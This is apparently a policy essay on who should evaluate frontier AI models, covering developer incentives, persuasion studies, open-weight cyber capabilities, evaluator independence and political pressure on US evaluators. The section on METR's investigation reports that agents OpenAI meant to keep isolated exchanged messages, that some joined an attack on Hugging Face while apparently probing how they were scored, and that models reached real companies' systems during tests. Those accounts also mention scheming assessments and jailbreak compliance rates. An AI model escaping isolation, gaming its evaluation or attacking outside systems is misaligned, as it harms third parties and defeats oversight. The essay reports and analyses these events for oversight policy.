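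Many people at these companies may believe that the dangers are real. That belief would explain why a developer tests for pandemic risks but says little about its carbon emissions. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "similar schools of thought" about AI risks among developers' employees and the outsiders who evaluate their models. This motive would persist after a change of government, but it depends on who works at the company and whether executives listen to them.

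Fear of liability could lead a developer to test for a risk or to avoid testing for it. A transcript in which a model helped a terrorist would be damaging evidence in court, so the developer has a reason to find the weakness first. But the case against the developer would be even stronger if it had found the weakness and released the model anyway. One interviewee told the Ada Lovelace Institute that some companies deliberately avoided evaluations so that nobody could hold them to account for flaws discovered later. Another said that companies were often reluctant to document the details of their tests because they feared liability.

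These motives are hard to separate because they are all reasons to test for spectacular harms. Developers seem to test for harm to outsiders when a single event could ruin the company, and to publish much less about harms that build up over many people or many years. Premise 2 is therefore too simple if it means developers neglect outsiders in general.

### AISI's experiments on persuasion

Much of AISI's testing covers the cyber and biological risks that developers also test. Its persuasion studies cover a risk that developers have less reason to test, because they would gain little by showing the public how well their products change people's political views.

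The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points on average, while models told to give facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

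Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training could matter more than size. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, shifted opinion by about 6 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the effect rose to about 9 points, making the small model at least as persuasive as one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A developer that tested only its own best model would not discover that a small public model could be this persuasive. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

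*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were each paid to prepare for about eight hours. AI still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Speed and volume seem to explain the advantage. When AI was limited to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

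However, how much AI changes people's opinions is a poor guide to how much it changes what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people that tested whether a conversation with AI could get people to sign real petitions. It raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. An evaluator that measured only opinions could therefore misjudge which uses of a model are most dangerous.

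Paid participants have a reason to keep talking to a chatbot, and a real campaign would struggle to hold people's attention for as long. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that signing a petition takes little effort, so the results may not apply to weightier decisions. The studies also don't show that only a government could do this research. Researchers from several universities took part in all three, and a well-funded university could probably have run something similar.

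### How far open models lag behind

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and cut off access, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed models is therefore a rough estimate of how long defenders have before attackers can use today's best abilities without safeguards.

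In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks to attack. A complete attack on one of these networks took 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on this network. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was further behind on the network, so the range describes the leading open-weight model better than open-weight models in general.

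Developers have the skills to make this comparison, but unlike AISI, which doesn't sell models, each has a stake in the result. A company that sells access to closed models gains if open-weight models look dangerous, and a company that releases open-weight models gains if they look safe.

The result is limited because the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag. It warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models had made in April 2026. Soon afterwards, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it well below the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

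### What governments leave out

Governments also choose which harms to give less attention to. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) described the institute's purpose broadly, as "advanced AI safety for the public benefit". A year later, the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

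Other social research continued after AISI changed its name. All three persuasion studies appeared after the change, and in June 2026 AISI also published RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose what they are when people ask. The new remit was therefore narrower, but it still went beyond weapons and crime.

Developers were losing interest in bias too. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release, and they saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. An interviewee from a commercial developer said that "given the current political climate" bias was something "we downplay". AISI doesn't fill this gap. Academics and other independent researchers do much of the work on bias, and they can test a finished model without the developer's help. But unless the developer discloses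 the underlying figures, these researchers can't work out what the model's data workers earned or reliably estimate the emissions from its training.

An evaluator that only tests models cannot measure job loss. That requires employment and wage records from across the economy, which statistical agencies collect. A government may well be the right body to study the problem, but that doesn't mean AISI or its American counterpart should do it.

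### Catastrophic and everyday harms

Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers have shaped the public agenda as well as their own. They say that centring evaluation on catastrophic risk favours a "developer-defined evaluation agenda" over more common harms that already occur. They point to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Under it, the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model that had escaped control.

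Kalkar and colleagues list eight American laws and proposals. Three are specifically about catastrophic risk, including the only two marked as mandatory for developers. Kalkar and colleagues would have independent verification organisations check how people use AI as well as the models themselves. For example, the same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening would need an outside check.

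Developers and governments have good reason to test for catastrophic risks first. A company can withdraw a biased hiring tool, and a court can compensate the people it rejected, but neither remedy would help the victims of a pandemic. Regulators can also learn from early cases of an everyday harm, while the first case of a catastrophe may be the one they most needed to prevent. Governments worried about biological weapons long before AI companies existed, so the priority did not come from developers alone. Kalkar and colleagues accept part of this reasoning, since they include severity and reversibility among their criteria for deciding which systems need independent checks.

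But having a reason to test for catastrophes first does not justify testing only for them. If a faulty model wrongly denied 100,000 people $10,000 each in benefits, the total loss would be $1 billion, the same as the threshold in Anthropic's draft. No single denial would make headlines, and the draft would not cover the denials even together. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer rules about rare disasters, because rules about everyday harms would affect far more of their customers.

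Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest, since they belong to organisations that work on evaluating AI and might have more to do under a wider remit. Their argument is strongest on coverage. If public evaluators and the law concentrate on the dangers that developers already test most, society gets a valuable second opinion on those dangers, but the harms that developers test least may still go unexamined.

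## Private evaluators chosen or paid by developers

A developer can respond to concerns about its own testing by bringing in an outside evaluator. Premise 3 casts doubt on this remedy, because an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract or invitation has a reason not to upset it.

Kalkar and colleagues describe two common arrangements, both of which let the developer set the terms. In one, the developer commissions and pays for the evaluation, which can create a conflict of interest. In the other, the developer doesn't pay, but it decides whether to give the evaluator access and can restrict what the evaluator reports.

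### Four questions about independence

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in some ways and not in others, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

- Who selects the evaluator? If the developer can pick another one next year, this year's evaluator has a reason to be gentle.
- Who pays? The danger is greatest if the fee, or the next contract, depends on the findings.
- Who sets the scope? An evaluator may report honestly on one model while the dangerous one sits next door.
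- Who decides what the evaluator can publish? A finding that stays inside the company may still improve the model, but the public can't act on it.

On 18 September 2026 more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under the letter's terms, no frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or reward it for particular findings, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. These conditions mostly concern money and ownership, so a developer could meet all of them and still choose its evaluator and decide which model the evaluator examines.

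### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence for Premise 3, which is a causal claim, comes from pollution audits in India. The state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different system. For two years, 233 of 473 plants were randomly assigned to the new system, while the rest stayed under the old one. Plants in the new system were randomly assigned an auditor instead of choosing one. Auditors were paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and a second team re-measured a sample of their readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

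Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of this size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

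Because the assignment was random, the difference can't be due to honest auditors ending up at different plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. The terms of the job seem to have mattered more than the auditors' character.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random selection, the central pool or the re-checks. It also doesn't support the idea that the state must do the testing, since the auditors in the new system were still private firms.

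The Gujarat case differs from AI evaluation in at least three ways. First, a second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare the result with a legal limit. Two competent teams testing whether a model helps with weapons may honestly disagree because they asked different questions or put in different amounts of effort, so a re-check is less likely to expose a lenient evaluator. Second, Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant for a bad report, which gave the plant a reason to clean up, but often nobody who receives a bad report on an AI model has that power. Third, assigning auditors at random requires a large pool, and only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model well.

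### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees. Boeing employees checked parts of the 737 MAX's design on the FAA's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

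A US House committee investigated and published its final report in 2020. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees with delegated authority said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, a delay that could be catastrophic. Four employees who acted for the FAA knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

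The Boeing case is weaker evidence than the experiment in Gujarat. Delegation had been normal in American aviation for decades while flying became much safer, and nobody knows whether FAA staff would have caught the fault. The committee also blamed the FAA, because the agency's managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

Boeing's delegated employees also worked for the same company as the engineers they checked, so they were more like a developer's internal testers than like outside evaluators. Evaluators from another organisation who work in a developer's offices don't depend on it for their salary or promotion, at least if the developer isn't paying their employer. But Boeing's employees helped a regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft. No frontier model needs such a certificate in the United States, so if a private evaluator is too lenient, there may be no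 later check to catch it.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then gave access to three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

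According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the researchers originally had two days at OpenAI but ended up with six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If OpenAI had held them to the original plan, they would have had to judge the incident from incomplete transcripts.

Six days was still too short for three people to read the material themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report described the agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A government team would have had just as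 many transcripts to analyze, though it might have brought more people.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

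That acknowledgement is probably the best direct evidence for premise 3 in AI. It is especially telling because METR does not take money from developers, so the researchers had no fee to protect. Their concern was for the public, which learns nothing from an investigation that never happens, but it still gave OpenAI some influence over how they described the company's failure. That influence was limited, since the report contained plenty that embarrassed OpenAI. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have had to worry about being invited back.

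### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to bring embedded evaluators into the company. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access like an employee's, and can observe a model during training and talk to the people who build it. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

By mid-November the companies had made quite different arrangements. Reuters' October reports, including *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, give most of Anthropic's terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of OpenAI's.

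| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | Anthropic | METR | METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies |
| Who sets the scope? | Not settled when the deal was announced | METR, except for areas Anthropic puts off limits | OpenAI picks the training run, METR sets priorities within it |
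| Who decides on publication? | Anthropic, which reserves approval over new evaluators' reports | METR, subject to narrow redactions | METR, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

The developer does the selecting in every case. The evaluator can decline, but it can't get in without an invitation.

### Accenture as a paid evaluator

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting company, six days after Amodei's pledge. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find their faults and testing their safeguards. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. Anthropic also says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

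Anthropic pays Accenture directly. AFP reports that the company justified this by citing the urgency of the work and said the funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

Accenture's size gives it some protection. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, compared with Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Losing Anthropic would hardly threaten the company, though it could threaten its evaluation team. The deal also leaves Accenture free to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

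Accenture's business of helping companies and governments adopt AI is a bigger worry than the fee, because a damning report about a leading model could discourage those same customers. The researchers' letter says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Whether Accenture meets that condition depends on how much of its consulting involves Anthropic's products.

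Tests run with paid contractors can also do damage. In 2026, models reached real companies' systems during tests run with Irregular, a contractor that evaluates models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks. After an accident like this, the developer and the contractor may both prefer an explanation that draws little attention, so a third party has to examine the test. Independence would not have prevented the accident, because an evaluator with no ties to the developer can also fail to isolate a dangerous model.

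### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position.

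Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that the account left out some of its discussions, and that the evaluators already known to the company controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports and redacted only confidential information.

Developers have secrets worth protecting. An evaluator who has watched one company train a model could carry valuable techniques to another, which would hurt the first company and might help a less careful rival. But the same information can be the best evidence about risk. For example, if a new training method makes a model much more capable, the details that the developer wants to keep secret are also the reason for concern.

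METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, gives six METR employees Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers, according to Reuters.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it publicly disagreed with the company, which had just given it access, by saying it was plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

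METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that the developer still had considerable control over what METR could publish. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

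Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly how much was withheld, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust. This is very different from a company evaluating itself, because METR saw the evidence. However, other experts can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly, and METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government evaluator might have to withhold the same material from the public, though it could share it with ministers or regulators.

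Anthropic divides outside evaluators into three tiers, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier have more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

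Anthropic can reasonably limit access at first for an evaluator that may not know how its models work and could publish mistakes. However, this makes SecureBio's future access depend on how the company it is reviewing judges its work. Anthropic could reward a thorough and critical review with more access, but SecureBio can't be sure that it will, so it faces some pressure to soften its criticism.

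### Does METR depend on developers?

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to pay for its own part in Anthropic's programme. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, quotes a statement on METR's website that companies had given it non-public access and computing credits for research. The credits were not a fee, but they had a cash value, so METR has at times accepted something of value from AI companies.

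Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Some of METR's critics think this requirement is too narrow. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are hard to avoid because the field is small, and many of the people who can evaluate frontier models have worked with the people who build them. They might make an evaluator sympathetic to a developer's view of which risks matter, even if they don't affect the evaluator's honesty.

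### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November that it had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Many safety researchers said the agreements fell well short of that promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

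The four evaluators have different jobs. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to judge four claims about the risk that models secretly work against the company, including whether training rewarded such behaviour and whether OpenAI could detect it. METR examines bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after final training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

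Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Work done mainly for the developer can't do much to reassure anyone else, though it may well make the models safer, and companies often hire outside specialists for such work.

In Apollo's case, OpenAI's control over scope matters most. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

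These rules would make it hard for a worried employee to tell Apollo about a problem that management had not mentioned. But Apollo can ask to speak to more people, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The company says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

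Employees may have had another reason for caution. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Korbak had been the technical contact for the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account.

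An outsider can't tell who is right about the dismissals. But embedded evaluators learn a lot from employees who are willing to talk, and the developer can fire those employees. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators will learn less, regardless of the terms of their contracts.

### Whether reputation keeps evaluators honest

Defenders of private evaluation can reply that an evaluator's business depends on its reputation. No one has reason to seek a second opinion from a firm known for approving everything, so an evaluator that hides one client's problems could lose all its clients.

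Suppose an evaluator has *N* clients, all worth the same to it. If it reports honestly on a dangerous model, it loses the developer as a client with probability *a*. If it softens the report, the truth comes out with probability *q*, and it then loses every client. It therefore loses an average of *a* clients by reporting honestly and *qN* by softening the report. If it cared only about keeping clients, it would report honestly when *N* is greater than *a*/*q*.

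In this illustration, *a* is 50%.

| Clients | Chance that softening comes out | Average cost of honesty | Average cost of softening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.5 clients | 2.5 clients |
| 5 | 5% | 0.5 clients | 0.25 clients |
| 1 | 5% | 0.5 clients | 0.05 clients |
| 5 | 25% | 0.5 clients | 1.25 clients |

Reputation protects the public well when an evaluator has 50 clients. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and they are both the evaluator's potential clients and the firms it judges. Reuters reports that the companies were considering a rule that would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The rule would protect trade secrets, but it would also push evaluators towards having only one client. The last row of the table shows that re-checks like those in Gujarat can make honesty profitable even with five clients.

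The calculation may be too favorable to private evaluators because it assumes that other clients leave when they learn that an evaluator was lenient. A developer with a weak model might prefer a lenient evaluator. Customers and the public would object, but they don't hire the evaluator.

It is too harsh in another respect. Many evaluators are non-profits whose staff took the job because they worry about AI, and METR answers to donors as well as developers. METR disagreed publicly with Anthropic, as one would expect of an organisation that valued its credibility more than an easy relationship. A developer may also want a strict evaluator, because approval from a lenient one won't convince anybody.

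But an evaluator that charges nothing can still lose its access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence and is one of Kalkar's co-authors, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's account of their editing after the Hugging Face attack supports her claim. A modest version of Premise 3 therefore holds. Depending on a developer seems to affect how evaluators write and what they can show, but it doesn't stop good ones from reporting bad news.

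### What the White House Accord leaves to companies

Independent evaluation is one of four safety measures in September's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, alongside companies' internal controls. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The one-page document does not specify how outside evaluators should conduct their reviews.

OpenAI says its four assessors support its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds it plausible that using them satisfies the accord. If so, a programme can meet the accord's terms while falling well short of what Altman himself promised. A developer could choose and pay its evaluator, limit the work to one model, and remove much of the evidence from the evaluator's report without clearly violating its commitments to the White House.

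Several proposals would change who holds these powers. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. OpenAI's programme includes conflict disclosures and such waiting periods. Kalkar and colleagues go further, proposing that the administrator of a common fund assign evaluators and pay them for reaching agreed milestones, whatever they conclude. This arrangement is close to the system in Gujarat.

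Another way to address the problem is to protect evaluators whom no developer has invited. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours, which shield researchers from legal retaliation for testing a model in good faith. These evaluators owe the developer nothing, but they are limited to what they can reach from outside, so they can't examine unreleased models or internal records.

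Premise 3 is a reason to take the choice of evaluator, and the payment, out of the developer's hands, but private firms could still do all of the testing under any of these reforms. A fund or a random draw works only if developers can't opt out when they dislike the evaluator they get. In Gujarat, the audits were compulsory and backed by a public regulator. For AI, somebody with legal authority would probably have to make developers take part, as some American states have begun to do by requiring audits or licensing auditors.

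## Political pressure on government evaluators

Premise 4 is that a government evaluator doesn't have the interest that distorts a developer's testing. AISI and CAISI don't sell models, so neither loses sales when a release is delayed. But elected politicians control both, and may have their own reasons to prefer certain test results.

### What a government may want from a test

At least six interests could distort a government's testing, and they don't all push in the same direction.

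| Interest | Where it comes from | Likely effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and investment | Governments want AI companies to hire people and build data centres in their country | Leniency towards companies that invest |
| National rivalry | Governments want their own country's companies to lead | Severity towards foreign models, silence about domestic ones |
| Loyalty to the administration | Political leaders can dismiss senior staff | Results that suit the leaders' current friendships and quarrels |
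| Fear of blame | Officials may have to answer for a disaster involving a model they cleared | Too much caution, or findings too vague to be wrong |
| Dependence on goodwill | Evaluators without legal powers need developers to hand over their models | Leniency towards companies that cooperate |
| Movement of staff | Evaluators often come from developers and may want to go back | Leniency, or the same blind spots |

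Fear of blame can make officials cautious. An official who clears a model that later helps to cause a disaster may face a public inquiry, but few people notice what they lose when an official delays a safe model. Officials can also avoid blame by never publishing a verdict, which leaves the public no better informed.

Interests can affect which models an evaluator tests and which results it publishes, even if every test is honest. Most of the evidence about CAISSI concerns its leadership, its choice of subjects and what it has not said publicly. In November 2026, critics told the Associated Press they worried that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, but they made no claim about any particular report.

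### CAISSI's directors

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The administration pushed him out after four days, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House asked Burns to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration, and in February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted it for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

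Nobody disputes that Burns left within days, but the explanation comes from unnamed officials. Some of them thought the feud with Anthropic was behind the removal, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. If they were right, staff had reason to think that a connection with the wrong company could end their careers. The White House could instead have been concerned about a conflict of interest, because a director who has recently left a developer might go easy on it. But a rule against such conflicts would apply to former employees of every developer, and might only require the director to stay out of tests of the old employer's models.

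Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. The administration didn't say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. But a Commerce Department official indicated that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). His departure is therefore much weaker evidence of political pressure than Burns's. NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head while keeping his other job.

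More junior staff have also had reason to worry about their jobs. In January 2025 a White House memo suggested that agencies consider dismissing probationary employees, mostly recent hires, who are easier to fire than other civil servants. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* reports that nearly everyone at the centre was on probation. The administration later clarified that it wasn't ordering dismissals, and the centre survived. According to the same essay, many people in Washington associated the centre with left-wing censorship of AI, although it had published nothing of the kind. An evaluator can therefore lose political support because of mistaken beliefs about its work.

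### The halt to public reports

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing before release. The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out the order. White House officials had also made it take down the announcement of its agreements with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The centre continued testing models internally.

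The accounts of these instructions also come from unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman said only that the administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. But anyone can see whether the centre publishes, and the Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

The centre still released two assessments of Chinese models while it was reportedly under orders to keep quiet. It published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and its joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Officials may have exempted work on Chinese models, or they may have approved these two reports individually.

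The same officials may also have gained direct control of the centre's staff. On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios about six months earlier to help manage the centre.

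The Associated Press gave a slightly different account in November. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both accounts describe control moving towards the White House, but neither establishes whether anyone has formally changed jobs. An informal arrangement also makes it harder to tell who is responsible if the centre delays a report or drops a test.

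### A testing framework that the public can't read

Trump's June order also required a framework for the voluntary tests by 1 August. A White House official told Semafor that the administration met the deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*), but it still hadn't published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

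The government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The article also cites a Politico report that the White House's testing framework would cover only the top American products and exempt cheaper ones. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* lists what remained secret, including the criteria for judging a model, the definition of a covered model and the "trusted partners" who may use it early.

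The secrecy of the pass mark matters because the administration has both friends and opponents among the developers. Outsiders can't tell whether officials lowered it for an ally or raised it for a company they disliked. Homeland Security Newswire warns that people may suspect cronyism when a model passes and political motives when one fails. It mentions the June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which the Commerce Department justified on national security grounds and lifted after nearly three weeks. The department may have been right about the danger, but outsiders had no published standard to check its decision against.

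Secrecy can also favour large companies over small ones. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed the framework with the White House, while the administration largely left developers of open models out of the preview. A small developer can't prepare for a test whose rules only its larger competitors have read. This would be a commercial bias in a public test, though it may be unintended if officials simply consulted the companies they already knew.

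Pressure to publish the framework came from several sides. Stan describes a coalition of groups from the left and the right that wanted to see it. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how it decided to limit access to models and to urge it to work with Congress on a public framework set by law. The senators argued that unpredictable, secret decisions could drive customers to Chinese models.

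A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Around the beginning of November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the National Cyber Director's office had since declined to hand over key documents. Unlike the halt to public reports, this refusal is documented in a letter from the office to the non-profit.

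### Reports on Chinese models

Public records partly support the charge that CAISI chooses its subjects to suit policy. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the centre to study Chinese frontier models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of whether they repeated Communist Party talking points. The centre's published assessments under Trump have concentrated on Chinese developers, whereas in late 2024, under President Biden, it and AISI published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

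The centre assessed several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found them behind American models in performance and security. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick announced the results and warned that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted. The results can support a warning about these models, but not about foreign AI in general.

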